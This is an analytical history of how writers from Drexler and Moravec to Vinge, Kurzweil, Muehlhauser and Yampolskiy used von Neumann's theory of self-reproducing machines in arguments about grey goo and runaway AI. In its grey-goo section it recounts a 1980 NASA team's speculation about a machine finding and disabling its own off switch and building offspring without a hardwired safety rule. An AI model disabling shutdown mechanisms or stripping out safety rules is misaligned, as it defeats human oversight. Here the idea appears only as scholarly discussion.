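Unlike Good, the American engineer Eric Drexler cited von Neumann's theory, but only to support the claim that machines can copy themselves. The citation is in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made "nanotechnology" a familiar word. Drexler also predicted that AI would design new technology at enormous speed and warned that tiny copying machines might get out of control, but von Neumann's theory doesn't support either of these claims.

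The main device in the book is the assembler, a programmable machine, much smaller than a living cell, that would build things by holding reactive molecules in chosen positions until they bond. One assembler could hardly make enough of anything for a person to see, so Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers.

### The citation

Drexler wrote that scientists had generally accepted self-replicating machines as possible since von Neumann outlined the principles in 1951, the year the Hixon lecture appeared in print. He added that biologists had since learned how cells copy themselves and found that they follow the same principles. He argued that life proves self-replication is possible, just as birds prove that flight is possible.

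This is a fair use of the theory. A cell reads its DNA to build proteins and also copies the DNA for its offspring, and von Neumann's machine uses its tape in the same two ways. "Generally accepted" was a slight overstatement, since the NASA team that studied the subject in 1980 complained in *Theoretical Background* of a "very deep-seated resistance" to the idea.

Cells are better evidence for Drexler's purpose than von Neumann's proof, because the proof concerns hypothetical parts, whereas a bacterium is made of real molecules and finds its own materials and energy. Drexler's argument would have lost very little without von Neumann. He did not use the conjecture about a critical size, or the claim that complexity can grow explosively above it.

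His ideas about evolution drew on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had popularised the word "replicator". Drexler's glossary defines a replicator broadly as something that can make a copy of itself, and narrowly as something whose copies also include any changes it has undergone, as a gene's do. A rabbit is a replicator only in the broad sense, because its young don't inherit a notch in its ear. The notch is like a change to the working parts of von Neumann's machine that isn't recorded on its tape. Assemblers can become numerous if they are replicators only in the broad sense, but a lineage can accumulate improvements only if its members are replicators in the narrow sense.

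Drexler denied that assemblers could make "everything that could exist", as Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Von Neumann's universal constructor has a similar limit, since it can build only what its stock of parts allows.

### NASA's lunar factory

Drexler's chapter on replicators opens with a radio report from March 1981, in which a NASA scientist predicted self-replicating robots within twenty years. The previous summer, a NASA team had studied what such a system would involve. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) contains the team's plan for a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" and could produce its own mass in a year.

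Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the lunar factory would work. It would make its own parts, whereas in von Neumann's model the parts float past ready-made. Paving robots melt lunar soil into slabs of basalt for the factory to stand on. Mining robots dig soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. Other sections turn these into parts and assemble the parts into machines, including more sections of the factory.

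The team's hardest problem was closure, its term for the factory's ability to make every material, part and tool it needs. If a 100-ton factory can make all but 4% of its own mass, each new one needs four tons of parts from Earth. If the number of factories doubles every year, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years, and the 512 built in the last year need 2,048 tons. The shipments have to double every year too, so even a small gap in closure eventually stops the growth.

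Freitas and Zachary write that designers of such a system can either start from the theory of self-reproducing automata or take existing factories and automate one operation after another until nothing is left for people to do. The theory gave the team confidence that the goal was not contradictory, but most of the lunar design came from the second approach.

*Conclusions and Recommendations* proposed starting with a robot that assembles another robot from supplied parts, much like von Neumann's machine floating on a lake of parts. Later versions would be supplied with less, until they received only raw materials. The team wanted a factory on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but NASA never built one. The study still influenced Drexler. Freitas and Merkle report that his designs of the early 1990s followed its two models, a single unit that copies itself and a whole factory that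 copies itself.

The team did not expect the factory to improve itself. Freitas and Zachary define replication as making a copy, growth as gaining mass, and evolution as gaining complexity of structure or function. They say a system may do any of these without the others. Later factories could be better than the first, but through "remote design and control", meaning people on Earth would send new plans.

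The word "explosive" had also changed its meaning by then. Von Neumann had used it for growth in complexity, but *Theoretical Background* uses it for growth in numbers. The paper says that once a universal constructor makes a copy of itself, including the instructions for making more, the process can become "explosive" and drive out machines that do not reproduce.

### A billion atoms at a million a second

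Drexler's best-known calculation is about numbers as well. He supposed that a replicator contains about a billion atoms and can put a million of them in place each second. Copying itself therefore takes

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so a machine working alone makes 36 copies in that time. But if every copy starts building too, the number of machines doubles 36 times, to

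2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736.

The table continues the calculation, on the assumption that the average atom weighs as much as a carbon atom.

| Time | Copies made by a lone builder | Machines if every copy builds | Their total mass | Atoms each machine places per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 10 | 1,024 | Far too small to weigh | 1 million |
| 10 hours | 36 | 68.7 billion | About 1.4 milligrams | 1 million |
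| 18.3 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 tonnes | 1 million |
| 38.3 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth | 1 million |

The last column never changes, because every copy is the same machine. After ten hours the whole population can build 68.7 billion times as fast as the founder could, but no machine in it has a design or skill that the founder lacked. The calculation needs only premise 1, that machines can copy themselves, and enough materials to keep them going. It does not support premise 2, that a machine's offspring can exceed it in some ability.

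Drexler did not expect the doubling to last. He wrote that the bottle of chemicals in which the replicators float would run dry long before they outweighed the Earth, and that a lack of room or resources can restrain any exponential growth. Each doubling uses as much material as all the existing machines contain, so a bottle ten times the size would prolong the growth by less than an hour.

Space can limit growth even more tightly. Suppose the replicators are cubes that stick together in a solid block, and only the outer ones can reach the chemicals. If the block starts as one machine and gains a layer on every side each 1,000 seconds, after ten hours it is 73 machines wide and contains 73³ = 389,017 of them, far fewer than the 68.7 billion that doubling would produce. To keep doubling, the machines would have to spread out, or something would have to carry supplies to those in the middle.

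### Did the case for thinking machines need von Neumann?

Drexler's chapter on AI does not build on von Neumann's theory of automata. He expected computers to take over more and more design work until they could turn a broad specification into a detailed plan with little or no human help. He called this automated engineering. Design involves proposing possibilities, testing them against a standard and keeping the best, and he saw no reason a machine could not do all three.

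Drexler's main example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that worked from rules of thumb. Some rules suggested what to try, while others judged the results, proposed new rules or rated old ones. Eurisko could therefore improve part of its own method of improvement, which meets premise 3's requirement that offspring be better at designing machines than their parents. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982.

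Eurisko is weak evidence for runaway self-improvement, however. Lenat guided it closely and credited himself with about 60% of the first victory. The program also did not go on to design successively better versions of itself.

Drexler's other argument was about speed. He expected computers built by assemblers to think more than a million times faster than a human brain. At a million times the speed, a year of human thought would take about 32 seconds. But faster thought doesn't shorten a month-long test of a new machine, which is the difficulty with premise 5, that time, materials and testing do not stop the process. Drexler's partial answer was that engineers could simulate molecular machines on computers and have designs ready before anyone could build them.

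Drexler predicted that many technologies would leap quickly to the limits set by natural law, and that progress in those fields would then stop on a "lofty plateau". This forecast is more modest than endless improvement, but it would still take technology beyond human understanding. It also depends on premise 4, that gains do not shrink too fast. Von Neumann's work does not establish how high the plateau is, or whether designers would find the last improvements much harder than the first.

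The case for automated engineering does not depend on self-replicating machines. Ordinary factories could make the computers, and the programs running on them could design better programs. Assemblers would add cheap hardware. In the book's foreword, Marvin Minsky imagined people combining tiny parts into intelligent machines with trillions of processors working in parallel. Self-replication would help supply the parts, but someone would still have to work out how to make the machines think.

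### Grey goo and runaway AI

Drexler begins his chapter on dangers by naming both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as threats to life on Earth. He then describes them in turn, and the two are quite different.

The first threat became known as "grey goo". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "plants" might crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. He explained that such replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was meant to suggest that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass.

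Grey goo doesn't need to be intelligent or to improve. A single design that can copy itself using whatever it finds is enough. A dangerous AI, by contrast, might never copy itself. The NASA team had already distinguished the two dangers in 1980, writing that artificial intelligences might become adversaries "whether they reproduce or not", and that replicating systems might become a threat whatever their intelligence.

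The team also asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable an off switch inside itself. They thought it would need at least the abilities to form new concepts, inspect itself, write programs and rebuild its own hardware, but they did not list the ability to reproduce.

But the team did see two ways copying could make intelligent machines harder to control. One comes from Richard Laing's work on machines that reproduce by inspecting themselves. Engineers might try to protect a safety rule by wiring it into the hardware and leaving it out of the machine's stored description. A machine that can inspect its whole structure might still find the rule and then build offspring without it. This applies automata theory to the control of AI, but it draws on Laing, not von Neumann. It shows only that such a machine is possible. The machine would also need to understand what the rule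 does and have some reason to remove it.

The other is natural selection. Suppose machines help their own kind with repairs and energy. A machine that gives a false sign of kinship also gets this help, so it can make more copies of itself, which inherit the trick. Machines that can detect the trick then do better. The team noted that some biologists thought contests of this sort had taken our ancestors' brains "from dullness to sophistication" in a few million years.

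This comes closer than anything in Drexler's arithmetic to an argument that copying leads to intelligence. Replicators that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds could go through a million generations in 32 years, so speed need not be an obstacle. But bacteria have copied themselves quickly for billions of years without becoming intelligent. To evolve intelligence, replicators would also need errors that their offspring inherit, room for new generations, and surroundings in which a cleverer machine leaves more copies than a simpler one that takes fewer resources to build.

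Drexler connected replicators to AI mainly by considering what a state that had both could do. It could design new weapons with automated engineering and make them in huge numbers with replicating assemblers, perhaps before its rivals could respond. This in effect combines Good's designing machine with von Neumann's constructor, and Drexler saw that the two together could be far more dangerous than either alone. But the improvement comes entirely from the design side, and the replicators let its results be built sooner and in greater quantity.

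### How Drexler changed his mind

Drexler's 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* described desktop factories that would make products with atomic precision, without free-living assemblers. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley denied that machines could place atoms and molecules with the necessary control. In 2006, a National Research Council committee found that the performance of such systems could be calculated but "not predicted with confidence".

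Drexler returned to grey goo in 2004 in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (Foresight Institute, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004). They argued that factories built from tiny machines don't need any part that can reproduce by itself, and don't need to be able to move about, live off natural resources or mutate gradually. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler said the message was that systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient.

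In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler is quoted as saying that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. But somebody would have to go to great trouble to make one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists five things that a runaway replicator would have to fit into one small package: a means of moving, a protective shell, a control system with a full set of plans, a way to break down the chemicals it meets, and the equipment to build copies. Von Neumann worked out the control system and the construction of copies. He took the chemistry for granted by supplying finished parts, and he said nothing about a shell.

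The word "exponential" in the paper's title still applies. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an anniversary edition of his book, wrote that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in hours or less. If each factory made another like it every ten hours, the number of factories would double 36 times in 15 days. Growth would be exponential, as in his 1986 account, but slower. Unlike the replicators in that account, every factory needs prepared chemicals, power and somebody to run it, and will stop without them.

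The proposal moves further from von Neumann by giving up mutation, since he counted the ability to pass on random changes as part of self-reproduction. Drexler and Phoenix wanted production without this ability, much as Moore had wanted artificial plants that could not evolve. Engineers still disagree about whether to rule out this ability. Ellery and Eiben raise the question in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* for a self-replicating machine they are designing for the Moon.

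In the 2006 edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complained that people had misread the book. He wrote that it had described sensibly designed replicators as dependent on specially prepared materials and "useful but harmless". Popular culture then turned them into bug-like robots that would inevitably eat the world, and officials embarrassed by this image rejected molecular manufacturing along with it.

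The complaint is partly fair. Drexler had presented grey goo as an accident to prevent, not as inevitable, and he had stated the limits on doubling. But his book also contained the name, the images of dust and pollen, and the calculation in which replicators outweigh the Earth in under two days. Frightened readers were reacting to a danger the book did describe, though they had missed the conditions he attached to it.

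Drexler later described AI improvement in a way that relies even less on self-reproduction. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing, training and testing a system, and that AI tools can automate these one at a time. Better tools would speed up the research that produces the next tools. Recursive improvement could therefore be spread across many programs, laboratories and people, without any single machine having to copy itself, rewrite itself or build its own successor. The cycle could still accelerate, and it might outrun human control if the people in it stopped checking what the tools produced.

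## How did Moravec join machine reproduction to machine improvement?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to reproduce and improve as parts of a single development. Drexler, by contrast, treated machines that copy themselves and machines that think as separate dangers. Moravec joined reproduction to improvement through an analogy with biological evolution, in which intelligent machines follow genes and human culture. His essays on this idea mention von Neumann but do not use his theory of automata.

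### Where von Neumann's name appears

Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) opens by saying that the first modern computers gave scientists like von Neumann and Turing hope that people might soon understand thinking well enough to duplicate it. Moravec does not mention von Neumann again, even when he describes "self-reproducing robot factories" in the asteroids. A companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), begins the same way and also leaves out von Neumann's automata theory. It uses the phrase "self replicating" only for a start-up message that spreads through the processors of a large computer.

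Moravec could have got the idea of factories in space from elsewhere. Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in the early 1970s that self-reproducing machines belonged on the Moon, on Mars or among the asteroids, where they could use sunlight and rock without harming the Earth. Frank Tipler, who wrote about self-copying spacecraft around 1980, started from von Neumann's universal constructor. According to *More Recent Developments*, he called the craft "von Neumann probes". Moravec could have made the connection to von Neumann in 1978, but he did not.

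Von Neumann's name was also in the manuscript of Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). The AI pioneer John McCarthy read the manuscript in 1986 and noted in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* that "von Neumann has two n's". The correction follows a query about where engineers built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, so the passage naming von Neumann was probably about the history of computing.

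By the end of the 1980s Moravec was publishing alongside people who worked on self-reproduction. His chapter *Human Culture* (1989) appeared in a volume edited by Christopher Langton, who had designed a small self-copying loop. But *The Universal Robot* (1991), a short statement of Moravec's whole argument, does not mention or cite von Neumann. It cites the 1961 edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which has a chapter on learning and self-reproducing machines, but only for early circuits that imitated simple nervous systems.

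### From cheap computers to factories in space

Moravec's argument starts with the price of computing. In 1978 he estimated that the brain's 40 billion neurons can each switch a thousand times a second. By that estimate, the brain was roughly a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a computer many AI researchers used. The largest scientific computers were 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost $10 million each, so matching a brain would take about 10,000 of them and cost $100 billion. But the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. Four more tenfold drops would cut the price to $10 million by the end of the century.

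Capable robots would then take over work in factories, and later in space, where keeping people alive is very expensive. In the asteroids, solar-powered machines would dig up raw materials, automatic plants would turn them into metals, plastics and semiconductors, and robots would make these into more robots and plants. Moravec's one condition for exponential growth was that the machines reproduce faster than they wear out. If every two factories build a third each year and one factory in ten wears out, the number of factories grows by 40% a year and doubles about every two years. If half of them wore out each year, the number would not grow.

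The argument so far explains only how machines would multiply. Moravec added their improvement in a few sentences. He wrote that the machines' "physical growth rate" would climb once space industry no longer needed people. Their "intellectual growth rate" would rise "similarly" when they surpassed people in intelligence, because they would use their discoveries to make themselves smarter.

Moravec's argument has a gap at the word "similarly". For physical growth, he described a process and said when it would work. Intellectual growth also needs a condition, perhaps that each generation's skill at design rises faster than the remaining problems get harder. This is premise 4, that the gains do not shrink too fast, and he assumed it here.

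### Three abilities in one list

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that machines would eventually know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Human culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next and no longer depend on human biology. He called this a "genetic takeover".

More than a century before Moravec, in the 1860s, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would succeed us. But *The Next Evolution* notes that he expected the machines to look after us, at least while they relied on us for maintenance and reproduction. The machines in Moravec's list no longer rely on us for these, so they lose that reason to look after us, and they can also improve themselves.

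Moravec had better evidence for self-improvement than for maintenance or reproduction. His asteroid factories would maintain themselves by recycling machines as they broke, which is closer to replacement than to repair. For reproduction, he offered the sketch of those factories, without the NASA team's analysis of whether a factory could make all its own parts. *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, adds that ordinary robots might help to assemble and test other robots. Self-improvement was already happening in part. By 1978 engineers were using computers to design most new computers and all new integrated circuits, though people still directed the work.

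A machine that can repair, build or redesign machines can't necessarily do the other two. Moravec's best reason for listing these abilities together is that people already do all three jobs for machines, so robots that can do any human job can do them for other robots. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected such robots by about 2050, able to do research and run companies as well as do manual work.

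This is a good argument for premise 3, that offspring are better designers than their parents, at least until machines match human engineers. As in Good's argument, the machines' ability to design follows from a broader ability they are assumed to have. Moravec expected "multitudes of cheap machines" to work as programmers and engineers. Reproduction supports the argument by supplying more of these machines, which speeds up the work, but ordinary factories could supply them just as well, as with Good's machines.

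### Evolution instead of a theorem

Moravec used the history of life to explain why improvement would continue beyond the human level. *After Life* begins with Darwinian evolution, which had selected about a billion bits of information on a "DNA tape". Moravec used this phrase only to say that genes store information, despite its resemblance to von Neumann's tape. Evolution then produced nervous systems that learn, and learning is faster than evolution because an animal can try something new without growing a new body. Language let people pass on what they had learned, which gave them a cultural heredity that changes much faster than their biological one. Moravec concluded that culture will advance even faster when machines can carry it on by themselves.

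Moravec expected improvement to continue because it had happened before and had sped up each time it moved to a new medium. This pattern gives his argument a direction that von Neumann's theory lacks.

He also used the history of life to predict when "truly smart machines" would arrive. In 1978 he counted about 300 million years from the first neurons to worms, a similar period from worms to primitive vertebrates, and another from primitive vertebrates to humans. Technology had reached electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Another thirty years gave a date of 2010. The calculation assumes that the stages correspond and that each takes equally long, and different milestones would give a different date. McCarthy thought Moravec's extrapolations of computer power were dull but "not inaccurate", though he wanted the book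 to be "more frank about its wishful thinking".

Better evidence is that intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived about a billion years ago and had only a simple nerve net, yet octopuses can learn to open a container to get food. Moravec inferred that intelligence doesn't require improbable leaps. That seems reasonable, but evolution doesn't push every line of descent towards intelligence, since most of the octopus's relatives are shellfish that hardly move.

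Moravec argued that societies compete and that those that expand fastest come to dominate. Communities in space with more machines and fewer people would grow faster, until hardly any people were left among them. Such competition favours intelligence only as long as extra intelligence speeds up a community's expansion by more than the resources it uses slow it down.

Moravec's analogy between robots and animals is weakest where runaway improvement would begin. *The Universal Robot*, which calls it a "loose parallel", describes four generations of robots that reach the level of reptiles, small mammals, monkeys and finally people. No animal can serve as the model for a fifth generation. For that stage, Moravec offered only the general observation that nothing suggests human ability is an upper limit. This is very probably true, but it doesn't show how quickly machines would surpass people.

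Some biologists doubt that culture can escape the control of genes. *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* describes a paper that reaches this conclusion from a mathematical model of how traits spread. For example, if a culture reduces the number of children people have, genes that make people resist it should become more common. But this selection takes many generations, and Moravec was writing about changes over decades. It also wouldn't stop machines that no longer needed people to build or maintain them.

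### Designing in stages

Moravec had one argument for premise 4 that doesn't depend on the analogy. Finding the best combination of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Kolmogorov had concluded from such growth that some searches would always be impossible. Moravec replied that designers can work in stages.

Suppose a device has 30 parts, and each can be one of two kinds. Trying every combination takes 2³⁰ trials, which is more than a billion. If designers instead divide the device into three units of ten parts and find a good version of each, they need only

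3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072

trials, plus a few more to plan how the units fit together. The result will probably be larger and less efficient than the best possible design, but they will have it far sooner. Moravec thought evolution had done the same, building proteins from amino acids, cells from proteins and organs from cells.

Moravec acknowledged that the effort of planning the stages grows exponentially with their number. Planning three stages might take 2³ = 8 trials. Planning 30 would take 2³⁰, as many as the original problem, unless the designers could divide up the planning too. So designing in stages can avoid one cause of shrinking gains, but it does not guarantee that each generation will gain as much as the last.

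Premise 5 holds that time, materials and testing do not stop the process, and Moravec also had first-hand experience of these limits. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle by television camera, and it took several minutes to process each picture. He often had to run it on tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, which took hours. Some promising ideas would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, so he couldn't reasonably try them. Faster computers would allow more experiments, and he expected the results to improve "the very systems being used", causing further speedups. Faster computers do shorten the tests for software. They help less with a robot factory, which has to run for years before anyone knows how fast it wears out.

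### Farmer and Belin's more careful version

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, made a similar forecast in an essay for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, expected organisms designed by humans to emerge within fifty to a hundred years, and then reproduce and evolve into something else. The essay came out in a book the following year.

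Unlike Moravec, they explained von Neumann's work. They described the spare parts, the stored description and the arms that assemble the copy, and wrote that self-reproducing machines are possible "at least in principle". They wrote that a pattern in the later grid model contains a description of itself, and that this information flows out through a "constructing arm" to build the copy. They did not mention the critical size or explosive growth, or suggest that von Neumann had shown machines would get better.

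If anything, they gave von Neumann too little credit, because they put the ability to evolve on their own list of the properties of life without mentioning that he had also required inheritable mutations.

Farmer and Belin also acknowledged that computer viruses, which had most of the properties on their list, evolved mainly when programmers rewrote them, because random changes almost always broke them. Most self-copying patterns on grids were just as fragile. They called making such patterns robust enough to evolve towards greater complexity "probably the central problem" of the field. Von Neumann left this part of premise 2, the claim that offspring can exceed their parents, unfinished.

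They thought artificial organisms could eventually rewrite their own genetic instructions instead of waiting for lucky mutations. They imagined a giraffe that realises its offspring would benefit from longer necks and alters its genes accordingly. A real giraffe can't do this, but a computer can read and change a program's instructions. At first people would make the changes, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars, and later the organisms would do it themselves. Laing had already shown that a machine could pass on changes it had acquired, but he did not give it a way to predict which changes would be good.

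Von Neumann's unfinished manuscript would have been closer support than anything they cited, since it suggests devices that rewrite a machine's description in response to its experience. But it would not have solved their main difficulty, which was that the process needs a good deal of intelligence to start. They wrote that more intelligent organisms would be better able to modify their own genomes. Once organisms were intelligent enough, better modifications could make them more intelligent, which could lead to further improvements. As evidence that this would happen quickly, they cited human culture, which had gone from early language to Moon landings in perhaps fifty thousand years. They therefore relied on much the same analogy as Moravec for premises 3 and 4.

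They were more cautious than Moravec about timing. Citing *Mind Children*, they expected computers to match the brain's raw power by about 2025. Because computer power was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, the date would move by only twenty years if their estimate of the brain's power was off by a factor of 1,000. They didn't think anyone could predict the arrival of the software in this way, since programs that learn, innovate and write other programs still required fundamental breakthroughs. In *Today's Computers*, Moravec had asked readers to suppose that software would keep pace with hardware.

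### How much theory did they need?

Farmer and Belin could fairly reply that they needed von Neumann only to rebut the objection that machines can, in principle, build only machines simpler than themselves. If that were true, a colony of robots would decay with each generation, however cheap computing became. Von Neumann showed that it is false. The remaining questions are about engineering and economics, and people make reasonable forecasts about those without theorems. Moravec could say the same, although he would be relying on a result he hadn't cited.

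This is a good defence against the charge that they misused the theory. It fully supports premise 1 in principle and shows that premise 2 is not absurd. But an argument that runaway improvement is possible doesn't establish that it is likely.

Both forecasts depend on the record of evolution speeding up as it moved from genes to learning and then to culture. Farmer and Belin noticed that culture also has a limit, since human brains can absorb only so much of what it produces. They expected artificial organisms to escape that limit. Those organisms might reach another limit, perhaps far above human ability, but neither the history of life nor von Neumann's theory gives us a way to estimate it.

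## How have singularity and AI risk writers cited von Neumann since Vinge?

Farmer and Belin described von Neumann's machine in some detail, but later writers on runaway AI have often taken only a sentence or a single word from him. Some quote a remark about a coming "singularity", some quote his conjecture about a critical size, and others use his self-copying machine to explain how a civilisation could spread through space. Of these, only the conjecture, which he never proved, is about machines that build better machines.

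### The remark about a "singularity"

Stanislaw Ulam was a Polish-American mathematician who worked with von Neumann at Los Alamos. In his 1958 memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

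Ulam had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years, so there is little reason to doubt that they had such a conversation. The wording is less certain because the sentence is Ulam's summary, and readers can't tell from it which of them used the word "singularity", a term both knew from mathematics. Ulam (1957) also admitted in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline, although he expected to have time for changes.

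In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, the size of 1/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. The function e^(1/z) has a stranger kind, called an essential singularity, at zero. The function's value is about 22,026 at z = 0.1, but only about 0.000045 at z = −0.1. If z can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely many times within any distance of the singularity, however small.

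Taken literally, the phrase suggests a future that nobody can predict rather than a quantity that shoots upwards, though Ulam may have meant it more loosely. Either way, the sentence isn't about self-reproducing machines. Ulam knew von Neumann's theory of them well, since he had suggested the grid of cells that von Neumann used in his later manuscript, and he would probably have mentioned it if the conversation had been about it. Von Neumann's article on the future, "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), also dealt with more ordinary technology, including nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate.

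### What Vinge and Kurzweil made of it

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity" in discussions of AI. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence and that progress would then escape human control. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

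Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Without superhuman intellect, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He credited Good, not von Neumann, with capturing the core of the runaway. Vinge went too far in writing that von Neumann himself used the term "singularity", which Ulam's sentence doesn't establish.

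Vinge's own argument for a runaway did not use automata theory. He argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine results instead of having to try things out in the world. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to people. He also wrote that the runaway might not happen if people could not automate the design of better hardware, because progress in hardware would then level off. Design is therefore the crucial step in his argument, as it is in premise 3, that offspring are better than their parents at designing machines.

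Vinge thought a machine that designs its successor was one possible route to the singularity. It might also come from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. None of these alternatives requires a machine that copies itself.

Vinge also doubted that speed alone would be enough. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of such a life would "add up to any human insight". The same doubt applies to copying, since a thousand copies of a dog's mind would be no more likely to reach such an insight than a single dog.

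In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil presented part of Ulam's sentence as a quotation from von Neumann and found two ideas in it, acceleration and singularity. He explained acceleration as exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by a constant factor. But Ulam had written only that progress was accelerating, and many other kinds of growth accelerate too.

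Exponential growth doesn't lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense. Something that doubles every year is about a million times as large after twenty years, but it is finite at every date. To become infinite by a fixed date, it would have to double faster and faster, for instance with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Kurzweil acknowledged that growth rates would stay finite, and used "singularity" for a period when technology would seem to expand at infinite speed.

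Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil described von Neumann's self-reproducing machine as one of the conceptual foundations of nanotechnology. Drexler used it similarly, to support the idea that machines can build and copy things. Kurzweil's case for superhuman AI depended mainly on the falling cost of computing and on progress in understanding the brain.

### From precursor to source

Other writers have connected von Neumann's theory itself to the intelligence explosion. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, wrote a survey called *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. It lists von Neumann's 1966 book among discussions of the intelligence explosion, though nearly all of the book is about other things, such as reliable computing and the design of the self-reproducing machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon presumably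 had in mind the sentence about explosive growth.

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the discussion site LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2012) quoted that sentence alongside the milder version from the Hixon lecture. He dated both correctly and labelled them a "precursor idea to intelligence explosion". The label is fair, because von Neumann did suggest, before Good, that machines might build machines of "higher potentialities". But Muehlhauser also wrote that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That is too strong, because von Neumann did not suggest that the more complex machines would be better designers, or explain why the gains would continue.

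A month later, Muehlhauser added in a comment that von Neumann "may have been the first to talk explicitly" about machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves. He supported this with a long quotation from the Hixon lecture. In it, von Neumann discusses "complication" and "higher entities" but doesn't mention intelligence. Even if complication counts as intelligence, von Neumann was not the first, since Campbell's 1935 story already had a thinking machine that set out to build better versions of itself. Muehlhauser did write "may", and his quotation included von Neumann's admissions that nobody had clearly formulated the concept of complication and that his own results were "very crude steps", so a careful reader could see that it was weak support for the claim.

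In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a later wiki article with several contributors, pedrochaves summarised Muehlhauser's work and added that "Good based his work on" von Neumann's speculations about complexity. The article gives no evidence for this. Muehlhauser's timeline only puts von Neumann before Good, and Good's own texts do not mention the theory of self-reproduction.

The wiki article contains other mistakes that a check against the timeline would have caught. It swaps the dates of Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and his 1993 essay. It also dates the first explicit statement of the risk to Good's 1970 paper, although the timeline quotes Good's 1959 warning that the outcome might be "the extermination of the human race". So the claim about Good's debt to von Neumann probably comes from another careless summary, not from separate research.

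One reader, Wei Dai, told Muehlhauser that the history did little to help people decide what to do about AI. Muehlhauser replied that it could help them judge how often people come to the same conclusions about AI risk independently, which is a good reason to get the history right. Good and von Neumann would count as two sources for the intelligence explosion only if they had reached the same conclusion independently; if Good had taken his idea from von Neumann, they would count as one. As far as the texts show, they worked independently and reached different conclusions, so von Neumann's authority adds little to Good's argument.

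### Yampolskiy's three quotations

Roman Yampolskiy brought von Neumann's "explosive" sentence to a wider audience. In his 2015 conference paper *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, he quoted it in full beside Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and Minsky's prediction about self-improving programs. He introduced the three quotations as echoes of Turing's proposal to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, and added that all three men had published on the subject in 1966. He used the same passage in a longer paper.

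| Passage | Yampolskiy's date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Turing on the child machine | 1950 | 1950 |
| Von Neumann on explosive growth | 1966 | Lecture in December 1949, printed in 1966 |
| Good on the ultraintelligent machine | 1966 | 1965 |
| Minsky on self-improving programs | 1966 | 1966 |

Von Neumann could not have been echoing Turing's paper, because he gave his lecture the year before it came out. He also didn't publish anything in 1966, because he had died in February 1957. The mistake seems to have arisen because Yampolskiy's reference list dates the sentence by Burks's 1966 edition of the lectures. Freitas and Merkle avoid the problem by giving both dates in their entry for the same lecture.

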